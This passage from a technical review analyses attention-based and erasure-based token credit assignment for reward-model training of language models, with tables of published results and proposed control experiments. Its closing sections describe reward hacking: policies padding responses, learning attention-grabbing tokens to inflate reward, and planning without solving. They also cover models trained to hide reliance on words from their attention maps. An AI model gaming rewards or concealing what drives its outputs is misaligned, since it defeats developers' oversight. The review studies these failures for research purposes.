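Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, leave out both raw attention and rollout. Their method compares the model's run on the original text with a run in which end-of-text tokens replace the words under study. Erasing a word changes the attention weights $P$ and the value vectors $V$ at once, and they divide the change in the attention output between the two:

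$$\Delta(PV)=\bar P\,\Delta V+\Delta P\,\bar V$$

where a bar means the average over the two runs. If a weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and a one-dimensional value from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.0. The change in value accounts for $0.4\times1=0.4$ of this and the change in weight for $0.4\times1.5=0.6$. Similar rules for the other operations carry the division back to the words.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score of seven methods on ten of 13 tasks. In mathematics, it scored 0.232 against 0.349 for the runner-up. Its contributions can be positive or negative and add up to the measured difference between the two runs, both properties that Cao and colleagues wanted from Shapley rewards. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, far fewer than the Shapley calculation. But Liang and colleagues explain the probability of a text rather than a reward score, and none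 of the other comparisons here uses a reward model either.

### What erasure tests cannot settle

Huang and Chan note that texts with missing words may be unlike the model's training data. This is a weakness of both ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests and SCAR's half-blank texts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that replacing words instead of deleting them keeps the length stable, but researchers then have to choose a replacement, and that choice made a large difference to P2T. Serrano and Smith avoided strange texts by erasing attention weights instead of words, but this tested only the last step of the computation.

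Erasing one token at a time can also miss real influence. Suppose a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough for a score of 4. Removing one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both words zero. An attention map that splits its weight between them would describe their influence better, but it would disagree completely with leave-one-out. Low correlations like those in Jain and Wallace's table can therefore reflect flaws in the measure used for comparison as well as in attention. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth.

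High agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove much either. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure the effect of changing one word while keeping the others fixed, so they should agree fairly well even where both miss an interaction. The comparisons between methods are similarly circular. AT2 was both trained and evaluated on erasures, and HETA's score includes the effect of masking a token. Such methods have an advantage in tests that erase tokens, whether or not those are the right tests.

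ReAGent, an attribution method from 2024, tries to avoid unnatural text by replacing words with likely alternatives from a second language model. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, it had the worst insertion score on all six benchmarks when ranking images and text together. It may be a poor method for such models, but it also measures the effect of plausible substitutions, whereas the test removes tokens altogether. Substitutions may be more relevant to credit assignment, since a policy chooses between plausible tokens.

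## What is known about attention inside reward models

None of the models in those comparisons was a reward model, and evidence on reward models is scarce. Critics of ABC cite the film review in which the method credited a full stop.

### One film review

In the example from Cao and colleagues, ABC assigned reward to the full stop and almost none to the words that carry the sentiment. SCAR gave 8.5 of the review's roughly 10 points to "deeply powerful and moving", 0.8 to the full stop and none to the end-of-text marker.

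This is one example, not a measurement. Cao and colleagues add that ABC tends to concentrate reward near the end of a response, but they give no average over many responses. The review also seems to come from their film-review task, where the reward model is a sentiment classifier that was not trained on human preferences.

The example may not be typical. If nearly all the attention fell on the last token or two, ABC would be almost the same as the sparse reward. But Chan and colleagues used the same kind of classifier, and learning was much faster with ABC than with the sparse reward, so the attention in their runs was probably more spread out.

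### Attention sinks

A full stop can draw attention for reasons unrelated to the reward model's score. It may be an attention sink, a token that draws much attention while contributing little information. Xiao and colleagues first described sinks in 2023, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025). They found that the first token of a text received a disproportionate share of attention, regardless of which token it was.

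*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) summarises one explanation for why heads put so much attention on the first token, which is that attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head in a reward model detects insults, and a five-token response contains none. If every scaled query-key product is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head mixes five irrelevant value vectors into its output. The model can avoid this by learning a key for the first token that always gives a product of 5. That token then gets 97% of the attention, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If one of the other tokens is an insult, with a product of 8, it gets 95% of the attention, and the head's output comes mostly from that token's value vector.

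This is a problem for credit assignment. A high weight on the sink means that nothing in the input was relevant to the head, but ABC would assign that token most of the reward because of its weight.

Researchers still disagree about how sinks form. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces them to the size of the first token's vector. In Llama-2-7B, the length of that vector and the attention to the token both jump at around the second layer. Sinks also appear in sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on meaning. Other researchers think that sinks keep information from different tokens from blending too much, or that they give the model a stable point of reference. These accounts may each be right about some models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in GPT-2, the base of Chan and colleagues'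 sentiment classifier, and notes that each component is missing from some models that still have sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists sinks in BERT, mixture-of-experts models and image models, so reward models probably have them too.

The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later position can attend to it. Punctuation is nearly as convenient because almost every text contains some. In the translation model NLLB-200, sinks depended on the token's identity, not its position. The language tag and punctuation marks were sinks, and more common marks drew more attention. The scoring token could plausibly become a sink too, because many reward models take the score from a marker at the end of every input, and a position can always attend to itself.

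### Measurements in a preference-trained reward model

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, measured attention in a reward model they had trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They recorded the kind of attention row that ABC uses, the one from the final marker, where the model computes the score. Their input format puts one marker before the prompt and a separator between the prompt and the response. The table gives average shares of attention in per cent.

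| Layers | Opening marker | Prompt | Separator | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 36 | 22 | 30 | 13 |
| 5–8 | 49 | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| 9–12 | 44 | 10 | 37 | 9 |
| 13–16 | 45 | 12 | 37 | 7 |
| 17–20 | 44 | 13 | 37 | 7 |
| 21–24 | 36 | 22 | 31 | 11 |
| 25–28 | 33 | 20 | 27 | 20 |

Two markers with no content of their own received between 60% and 89% of the attention, as expected of attention sinks. The response never got more than a fifth. Dou and colleagues built their reward models on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, so the chart stops just short of the last layer, the one ABC uses. The response's share was rising by then and may be higher there. The figures also don't show how the response's share was divided among its tokens, or how much attention the final marker gave to itself.

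### What rescaling removes and what it leaves

ABC's rescaling removes the two largest attention sinks in the table because both lie outside the response. Without rescaling, most of the reward would go to tokens that the policy didn't write.

Rescaling doesn't remove attention sinks inside the response. If the response gets 20% of the total attention, including 12% on its final full stop, the full stop's share after rescaling is 60%. The first token of the response may be another sink, as it seems to have been in Huang and colleagues' attention-weighted version of DPO. If the policy generates the end marker, that marker also counts as part of the response and gets a share.

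A developer could ignore punctuation before rescaling. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends this kind of filter for any analysis that uses attention weights. The filter risks discarding useful information, because some punctuation marks are more than sinks. A full stop can hold a summary of the sentence before it, which may be why FlowTracer gained from giving delimiters extra credit.

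A sink and a summary both have a high attention weight, but their value vectors should differ, because a sink adds little to the head's output and a summary adds a lot. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that combines the attention weight with the relative length and direction of what each token adds. When the researchers removed the tokens each measure ranked highest, contribution weights predicted the damage better than raw attention did for every model, dataset and removal rate they tried. They tested language models, not reward models. Nobody has reported whether the full stop in the film review was a sink or a summary, but this measure would show which it was.

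### Does the reward model read the prompt?

Dou and colleagues focused mainly on the prompt, which in their data includes the earlier conversation. They argue that reward models attend to it too little and often to the wrong parts. To test this, they gradually removed the prompt, starting from the beginning, and checked how often the model still preferred the response the labeller had chosen.

| Prompt removed | Accuracy |
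|---|---|
| none | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

With almost the whole prompt removed, the model's accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it judges responses partly on features that have little to do with the question. The small drop in accuracy with 90% of the prompt removed is weaker evidence of this, because the last tenth of a conversation usually contains the user's latest request, and Dou and colleagues found that the relevant information tends to be near the end.

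The same numbers allow a rough comparison of attention with erasure inside a reward model. In layers 25–28, the first half of the prompt got a little over 40% of the prompt's attention, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Judged by accuracy, attention greatly overstates how much the early conversation matters. But accuracy depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so if removing the early conversation lowered both scores by a point, accuracy would not change, even though the text had mattered to each score.

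Two further tests suggest that the model neglects context. In one, on a dataset where changing the scenario should reverse the preference between two responses, the reward model failed to switch in 81% of cases. In the other, Dou and colleagues edited prompts by hand. A response about meal planning scored 3.06 when the user wanted tips on switching to a plant-based diet and 2.91 when the user wanted to reduce their environmental impact.

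A second edited prompt supports the opposite conclusion. The user asked for laptops "suitable for everyday office work", and the response listed gaming laptops. When the researchers shortened the request to "a few more laptops", the score rose from 1.52 to 2.36. They present this as a failure because the user had said earlier that the laptop was for work. But the rise also means that the model had been using the deleted words to lower the response's score.

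Dou and colleagues also claim that the model attends more to the prompt when it judges correctly, but their published figures don't establish this. The attention shares add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they show how attention was divided within the prompt, not how much the prompt received.

Their remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the reward model's training loss. One raises the attention scores of prompt segments that another language model has labelled as relevant, and the other discourages attention from concentrating on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four outside test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. So training can change where a reward model attends without making it less accurate, though part of the gain may come from the extra information in the labels.

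ABC can only assign credit to tokens in the response, so it loses less when the reward model neglects the prompt and bases most of the score on the response. This neglect is a problem when the error lies in how the response fits the prompt. For example, "The capital is Canberra" is a good answer about Australia but a bad one about Canada, and the attention weights on those words can't show which country the user asked about.

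### Scores for every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied reward models without examining attention. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Because each response is a single token, there is no credit to divide among tokens, so the scores show directly what each model rewards.

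The models agreed only partly. Two from the same developer differed considerably, with one ranking "love" and "wonder" near the top and the other putting "freedom" first. One's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the other's were mostly fragments of computer code. The base model explained some of the differences even after the researchers accounted for public leaderboard rank. Most of the models also gave higher scores to more common words. After adjusting for how positive each word was, this held for five of the ten models on the original question and for eight when asked about the worst thing ever.

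An attribution perfectly faithful to such a model would pass these quirks on to the policy. For example, if a reward model overrates common words, accurate credit assignment will reward the policy for using them. Faithfulness to the reward model is therefore a weaker requirement than faithfulness to the labellers' reasons.

The study also shows how arbitrary the zero point is in practice. One model's average score was −30.4 and another's was 16.6. For the first, zero was almost nine standard deviations above the average, so it probably scored every possible answer below zero. If its scores for longer responses are similar, ABC would give every token a negative reward, even in good responses, and would penalize the tokens with the most attention most heavily.

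### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have compared a reward model's attention weights with the effect of erasing each token of a response. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a few hundred prompts and sample responses from the policy both before and after training, to cover the text that ABC would have to score. For each token $i$, they would record $d_i$, the leave-one-out drop in score. A thousand responses of 100 tokens would need about 101,000 forward passes, which a developer would run once for each reward model.

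The researchers should choose the null token in advance. They should use the same one for every method in the comparison, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* advises, and repeat the test with a second null token.

The main result would be the rank correlation between ABC's shares and the changes in score, calculated within each response and then averaged. It should be calculated once with the size of each change, $|d_i|$, to test whether attention falls on the tokens that affected the score, and again with the signed change, reversing the sign when the total score is negative, to test whether ABC credits the right tokens. A model that attends strongly to insults would do well on the first test but badly on the second.

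The controls matter as much as the correlation. In an example with invented numbers, the review "A moving film." scores 4.

| Token | ABC share | Score lost when replaced | Share of the total loss | ABC share, full stop ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| moving | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |

Kendall's $\tau$ between the ABC shares and the losses is 1 among the three words alone and 0.33 with the full stop included, so the full stop causes all of the disagreement. A developer could fix that by filtering out the full stop, whereas a low correlation among the words would be a much more serious problem.

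A uniform split doesn't rank the words, so a rank correlation can't be used to compare it with ABC. The researchers could instead measure the share of the reward that is misplaced, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between a method's shares and the correct ones. Here ABC misplaces 57.5% of the reward and a uniform split misplaces 50%, even though only ABC ranks the words correctly. Ignoring the full stop reduces ABC's figure to 17.5%.

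Position needs its own control, because attention that merely rises towards the end of a response could match the changes in score by accident. For each token, the researchers would take the average ABC share at the same distance from the end in other responses. If those averages predict the changes in score as well as the real weights do, ABC only distributes the reward by position, which a developer could do without reading the attention.

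Replacing one token at a time misses words that duplicate each other, so some trials should erase random groups of tokens. It would also help to add a phrase with a known effect on the score, such as "you idiot", to good responses and check whether attention moves to it. Running every test on both a sentiment classifier and a preference-trained reward model would show whether ABC's good results on film reviews apply to chat.

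## Do more faithful rewards train better policies?

We have no direct test of how faithful ABC's token rewards are, so training results are the next best evidence. If faithfulness helps learning, methods that measure each token's effect on the score should train better policies than ABC does. Cao et al., Koo et al. and Li et al. each compared their own method with ABC. Hu et al. did not test ABC, but they compared RED and P2T with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, DATC.

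The first number in each cell below is the average reward on test prompts. The percentage, where there is one, is how often a language model judge preferred the policy's response to one from the model before preference training or, in the last row, to a fixed reference response. "Sparse" means PPO with the whole score at the last token, or GRPO in the last row. Each task has its own reward model, so rewards are comparable only within a row. UltraFeedback is a collection of general instructions, and Nectar is a collection of chat prompts with seven ranked responses each.

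| Source | Data and policy | Seeds | Sparse | Uniform | ABC | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Film reviews, GPT-2 small | 5 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | SCAR 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues | TL;DR summaries, Pythia-1B | 5 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | SCAR 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues | Helpfulness, OpenLLaMA-7B | 5 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | SCAR 7.31 |
| Koo and colleagues | Helpfulness, OpenLLaMA-7B | not stated | 5.94, 48.7% | – | 6.24, 51.4% | SHAP 5.91, 54.0%; LIME 5.86, 54.4% |
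| Koo and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | not stated | 4.35, 57.6% | – | 4.42, 61.4% | SHAP 4.46, 53.8%; LIME 4.46, 59.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Nectar, LLaMA-7B | not stated | 1.46, 33.5% | – | −0.43, 28.5% | RED 3.48, 59.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Nectar, Llama-3-8B | not stated | 3.97, 38.0% | – | 2.48, 28.0% | RED 5.63, 44.5% |
| Li and colleagues | TL;DR summaries, LLaMA-7B | not stated | 0.22, 56.5% | – | 0.15, 60.5% | RED 0.22, 65.5% |
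| Li and colleagues | TL;DR summaries, Llama-3-8B | not stated | 1.88, 79.0% | – | 1.68, 78.5% | RED 1.99, 78.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Qwen3-14B | 3, DATC only | 10.87, 37.4% | – | – | P2T 10.96, 36.4%; RED 6.14, 13.2%; DATC 13.35, 49.6% |

The ABC figures in the first three rows come from Zhang, who co-developed SCAR and describes the same runs.

### ABC against direct attribution

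SCAR earned a higher reward than ABC on all three tasks its developers tested, but some leads are more convincing than others. On summaries, ABC averaged 2.85 ± 0.21 and SCAR 4.35 ± 0.11, a clear difference. On film reviews, ABC averaged 8.48 ± 1.60, so SCAR's lead of 0.79 could easily be chance. In dialogue, the error bars are 0.01 or less for every method. Reinforcement learning runs rarely agree that closely, so the error bars may leave out much of the variation between seeds.

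SCAR also takes more compute. In a comparison of single runs on summarization, token-level SCAR achieved less reward per GPU-hour than ABC, while phrase-level SCAR achieved more. The two versions of SCAR reached about the same reward after the same number of training steps, so crediting individual tokens instead of phrases had no visible benefit.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, ABC scored below ordinary PPO in all four comparisons. They suggest that the attention weights misdirected the policy by misrepresenting what determined the reward model's score. That may be right, but they did not check the weights. The reward's arbitrary zero point may also have contributed, because ABC behaves differently when scores are negative. The zero point can't be the whole explanation, because on Nectar ABC fell behind PPO both with LLaMA, where the starting policy averaged −1.8, and with Llama 3, where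 it averaged 2.5.

Part of RED's advantage came from subtracting the prompt's score rather than from how it divided credit among tokens. When Li and colleagues added that score back, spread evenly over the tokens, RED's reward on Nectar with LLaMA fell from 3.48 to 2.77. Ordinary PPO reached 1.46, so the subtraction accounts for about a third of RED's gain over PPO.

They also tried RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. With LLaMA on Nectar, the average reward was −0.08 for plain RLOO, −0.72 with ABC and 0.25 with RED. As with GRPO, splitting the total reward across tokens should make no difference in RLOO's usual form. Either these runs used a version of RLOO that works with per-token rewards, or chance can produce a gap of almost one point.

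The table contains nine comparisons of ABC with the sparse reward. ABC had the higher reward in four and the lower reward in five. The disagreement is hardest to explain on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where three groups used a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. ABC beat the sparse reward by 0.77 in the original tests by Chan and colleagues and by 0.30 in those of Koo and colleagues. It lost by 0.34 in those of Cao and colleagues, who had reused Chan and colleagues' code for this task. (They also tried to reproduce the original summarisation results, had difficulty, and switched to different code.)

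The results for the uniform split are just as inconsistent. In dialogue, it scored 0.66 above the sparse reward for Chan and colleagues but 0.76 below it for Cao and colleagues. On film reviews, it scored 0.61 below for Chan and colleagues and 0.87 above for Cao and colleagues. Chan and colleagues averaged over the whole of training, while Cao and colleagues scored finished policies, which may explain some of this. But the uniform split would then have to learn fast and finish low in dialogue, and learn slowly and finish high on film reviews. Either way, the gap between the uniform split and the sparse reward differed by about 1.4 points between the two groups. SCAR's lead of 0.8 over ABC is therefore weak evidence that it works better because its credit is more faithful.

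### Reward and judged quality

Which method looks best can also depend on the measure. In the helpfulness runs by Koo and colleagues, ABC had a higher reward than SHAP or LIME but a lower win rate. In the UltraFeedback runs, ABC had the lowest reward but the highest win rate. On a third measure, MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations out of 10, SHAP scored 7.81 in those runs, while ABC and LIME both scored 7.28.

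Koo and colleagues take the helpfulness results as a sign that explanation-based rewards avoid overfitting to the reward model. The UltraFeedback results don't fit this explanation, because SHAP had a lower win rate than the sparse reward. Chance may explain much of the pattern. The win rates come from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points before counting variation between training runs.

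These runs may also be weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because the softmax may have flattened the SHAP and LIME values into nearly equal shares. Without a uniform baseline, we can't tell whether either method did better than an even split.

Koo and colleagues got their best results by mixing signals. A mix of SHAP and LIME reached a reward of 6.58 and a win rate of 56.3% on the helpfulness data, and 4.51 and 64.8% on UltraFeedback. Adding ABC's attention to the mix lowered the win rates to 51.0% and 59.6%. The drop probably shows that 25 trials were too few for the larger search, which is also their explanation. It is weak evidence against attention, because a good search would have given a harmful signal a weight of zero.

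In SCAR's evaluation, LLM judges compared the trained policies directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 1,000 pairs of summaries and preferred SCAR's to ABC's 60.3% of the time and to the sparse-reward policy's 61.2% of the time. The two rates are close, so the judge probably found little difference between ABC and the sparse reward, even though ABC's average reward was 1.25 higher. In dialogue, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SCAR won 54.9% of comparisons with ABC and 56.3% with the sparse reward, so ABC looks no worse than the sparse reward there, despite its lower average reward.

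RED's results on Nectar with Llama 3 show a similar gap between reward and quality. Its average reward was 1.66 higher than PPO's, but when GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the starting model's, RED's margin of wins over losses was only slightly larger (13 points against 12.5). RED won 44.5% of its comparisons and lost 31.5%, while PPO won 38.0% and lost 25.5%. The rest were ties.

The average reward is still a sensible measure of credit assignment, because the algorithm's only task is to raise it. But a developer can't tell from it whether the resulting policy is better.

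### Explaining the score or crediting the choice

SCAR, RED, P2T and DATC each rank first in the paper that introduced them. In the runs by Hu and colleagues, though, RED fell far below GRPO, and P2T was about level with it. Developers tend to know their own method's settings best, so results from other researchers deserve extra weight.

The comparison between P2T and DATC is the most informative one here, because both start from the same measurement, the gradient of the score with respect to each input token. P2T uses the gradient to estimate how far the score would fall without the token. DATC uses it to estimate the score with each of the other tokens that the policy might have chosen. Let $C(b)$ be the estimated score with candidate $b$ minus the average over all candidates, weighted by the policy's probabilities $p(b)$. The credit for the chosen token $a$ is

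$$d=\frac1\sigma\Big[p(a)\,C(a)-\sum_b p(b)^2\,C(b)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. In the Canberra example, suppose that $\sigma$ is 1 and the estimates are 2 for "Can" and −1 for "Sydney". With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the values of $C$ are 1.2 and −1.8, and "Can" gets a credit of 0.72 − 0.144 ≈ 0.58. At "berra", suppose the policy's probability is 99.9% and the only alternative would score −3. The credit for "berra" is then about 0.00001. P2T, by contrast, could give "berra" a large share.

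DATC won 49.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and P2T won 36.4%. We would expect this if useful credit has to reflect the policy's choices as well as the score. But there are other possible reasons. For example, P2T changes each token's reward only slightly, whereas DATC can multiply a token's advantage by up to four. DATC's gain was also much smaller when training started from a stronger model. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, DATC won 73.7 ± 1.6% and GRPO won 72.8%.

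Hu and colleagues also ran a control that the comparisons with ABC lack. They shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens of each response, which kept the weights just as uneven but broke their connection to the text. The win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. So DATC's whole gain depended on which tokens received more weight. Those weights were useful for the update, but not necessarily faithful to the score.

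### Where P2T's gain comes from

On mathematics problems, P2T raised average accuracy from 48.0% with GRPO to 53.8%. P2T also uses a process reward model's step scores, which the GRPO baseline lacks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token credit. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* separates the two effects for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding the step scores alone raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 50.6%, and adding the token shares raised it another 3.2 points to 53.8%.

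Accuracy hardly changed as the token bonus grew fourfold, staying between 53.2% and 53.8%. The choice of process reward model mattered more, with three models giving 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%. With the weakest of them, the full method did slightly worse than using the best model's step scores alone. No run used random or shuffled shares, so it isn't certain that the 3.2 points came from identifying the right tokens.

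P2T did 1.2 points better without signs than with them, which weakens the objection that attention weights can't be negative. But the comparison is a limited test because the sign affects only P2T's small bonus, and the doubts raised earlier about these figures also apply.

By contrast, when Hu and colleagues removed the direction from DATC's credit and kept only the sizes of the two gradients it compares, the average reward fell to −4.02, well below the 3.75 of the policy before reinforcement learning. The win rate fell to 1.5%. Part of this drop may simply be because, without the direction, DATC's formula gives tokens with large gradients more weight in good responses and less in bad ones, so the policy drifts towards such tokens whether or not they help. Even so, the result is a reason not to dismiss the sign based on P2T's 1.2 points.

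### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the four groups measured how the faithfulness of its credits related to how well its policies trained. Li and colleagues came closest, but they measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. They asked 20 people to judge whether RED's token rewards highlighted the most important words in ten responses each, and the answer was yes for 97% of the responses.

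A better experiment would train policies that differ only in how they split the same score:

| Run | Token shares | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | everything on the last token | baseline |
| Uniform | equal | density, compared with sparse |
| Position average | ABC's average share at that position in other responses | position, compared with uniform |
| Shuffled ABC | ABC's shares in random order | unevenness, compared with uniform |
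| ABC | ABC's real shares | fit to the particular text, compared with position average |
| Leave-one-out | proportional to the size of each token's measured effect | more faithful placement, compared with ABC |

The leave-one-out run should ignore signs at first, so that it differs from ABC in only one way. Another run with signs would show what negative credit adds. The leave-one-out shares also need shuffled and position-average versions, in case they differ from ABC's mainly in how uneven they are or where in the response they fall.

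Parts of this design already exist in other settings. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of agents that act over several turns, shuffles credit among an agent's actions in one control and spreads it evenly over the tokens in another. *ARCA* (2026) makes the token weights in each response add up to 1 and compares them with equal weights, so that a method can't win just by making larger updates.

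To test the effect of faithfulness itself, the researchers could shuffle the leave-one-out shares among a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the tokens. They would then run an erasure test on each version and train a policy with it, to see whether policies get worse as credit becomes less faithful. They should also repeat the main runs using the shares to weight the advantages. Splitting the reward before computing the advantages can push the policy towards the wrong token even when the shares are exact, as the Shapley rewards for "Not good" and "Not bad" did. This could hide a benefit of faithfulness.

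If both methods varied as much as ABC did on film reviews, detecting a difference of 0.79 with 80% power would take more than 60 seeds per method. That is feasible with GPT-2 but not with a large chat model, so it would make sense to run every comparison on small models and repeat only the decisive ones on a larger model. People, or a judge that played no part in training, should also compare the finished policies.

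## Can a policy learn to exploit attention-based rewards?

A policy can raise its reward without writing better responses, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can pad its responses when the reward model overrates length. Attention-based credit (ABC) could make reward hacking worse in two ways. A policy can already learn to exploit the reward model's flaws under the sparse reward, but it might do so sooner with ABC, which speeds up the learning of anything that raises the score. Because of how ABC splits the reward, the policy might also learn to write words that attract attention but do nothing for the score.

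### Learning existing flaws faster

According to *ODIN* (2024), verbosity is the most common form of reward hacking in practice. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such habits spread because a reward model compresses many human criteria into one number, so surface features such as length or deference can stand in for quality. These features are easier to produce than better reasoning, and stronger optimisation pushes the policy further towards them.

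Ordinary PPO is enough to make a policy exploit its reward by padding responses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. PPO raised the average response from 142 to 341 tokens, while overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. A method that reaches a given reward in half as many steps, as ABC did on film reviews, would probably also produce padded responses sooner.

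Attention may also be a poor guide on the responses that the reward model misjudges. In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) divided each prompt and response into ten equal parts and added up the reward model's attention from beginning to end. The total grew fairly steadily when the model had judged correctly, but jumped in the last few parts when it had misjudged. ABC would then put much of the credit on the closing words of responses whose scores were wrong. Zang uses "attention hacking" to mean this weakness of the reward model, not a policy exploiting it. The finding is only a correlation, so the jump may be a symptom of the misjudgement rather than its cause.

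### Attracting attention for its own sake

In the earlier example of two endings with the same score, PPO favoured an exclamation mark only because it received more attention than a full stop. In a longer response, the size of this incentive depends on which tokens lose attention.

Suppose a ten-token response scores 4 and every token gets the same attention, so each earns 0.4. The reward-to-go at the sixth token is 2. If the policy instead picks a sixth token that draws five times as much attention as each of the others, the last five tokens get 9/14 of the attention, and the reward-to-go rises to $4\times 9/14\approx2.57$. The extra 0.57 comes from the first five tokens, whose rewards aren't included in the reward-to-go at the sixth. Even if the new token lowered the response's score to 3.2, its reward-to-go would be 2.06, still slightly higher than the original token's.

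The gain can't exceed the reward that earlier tokens would otherwise have received, which is 2 in this example and zero at the first token. A token that takes attention away only from later tokens gains nothing. As with the two endings, a negative score reverses the incentive.

The policy can learn this without access to the attention weights, by occasionally sampling a token that draws attention and receiving a higher reward-to-go. Attention sinks suggest that such tokens exist, since some sinks draw attention almost regardless of the text. But the policy has little to learn from a final full stop, because nearly every response already ends with one. The incentive matters where the policy has a real choice between tokens that draw different amounts of attention.

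### Models trained to hide what they use

The best-known demonstration that training can manipulate attention comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained classifiers to give almost no attention to words that the classifiers still relied on. They chose the words in advance and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

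where $a$ is the total attention on the chosen words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that the researchers had adjusted to make gender informative. In another, pronouns alone determined the right label. The table gives results for BERT with $\lambda=1$ and attention averaged over heads.

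| Version of BERT | Occupation: attention on gender words | Occupation: accuracy | Gender: attention on gender words | Gender: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.9% | 97.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| With the penalty | under 0.001% | 97.2% | under 0.001% | 99.9% |
| Gender words removed or masked | – | 95.0% | – | 72.8% |

The penalised models must still have used the gender words, because models without those words did worse. Manipulating attention sometimes reduced accuracy more. On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence added, penalising an LSTM's attention to the review cut its accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT lost almost no accuracy.

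Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models got around the penalty. The LSTM copied information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer, so it still classified over 99% of the gender examples correctly when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero. A simpler model, which could not pass information between words, made the vectors of the penalised words much longer to offset their small attention weights. Three people who inspected attention maps for the occupation task suspected a gender influence in 66% of the ordinary LSTM's predictions and in none of the manipulated LSTM's.

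A reward model from an untrusted source could score responses accurately while its attention weights caused ABC to assign credit to the wrong words. A developer who checked only the scores would not find the problem.

The result does not show that a policy would do the same to a frozen reward model. Pruthi and colleagues changed the weights of the model that produced the attention, using a loss that directly penalised attention to particular words. During ABC training, the reward model's weights never change, and the policy can influence the reward model's attention only through the text it writes. Pruthi and colleagues' setup is closer to methods such as FlowTracer and CompPO, which assign credit using the policy's own attention, because every policy update also changes the weights that produce that attention.

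### How policies exploited other dense rewards

The closest evidence on how policies respond to dense rewards comes from mathematics, where process reward models score each step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the sum of future step scores, the usual reward-to-go. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

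Their fix replaces the sum with the minimum of the future scores. Suppose two planning steps score 0.9 and 0.8, and a wrong calculation scores −0.3. The sums of future scores are 1.4, 0.5 and −0.3, so training encourages both planning steps. With the minimum, all three steps get −0.3. The method approximates this by giving each step the reward

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

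At the temperature used for training, $T=0.1$, nearly all the weight in this example falls on the worst step.

The minimum kept training stable for over 200 steps and raised average accuracy to 49.3%. But around step 270, the policy began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you". The reward model gave these high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow. This happened in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. Adding correct answers for about a tenth of the problems prevented it and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

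The weights in this formula add up to 1, like attention shares, but each multiplies its own step's score, so the total depends on the steps' individual scores, whereas ABC's weights all multiply the same score. A policy trained with ABC therefore can't accumulate reward by adding steps that score well on their own, which was the flaw in the summed rewards. ABC also doesn't score each unfinished response, as RED does, so the "Thank you" failure is a more direct warning for RED.

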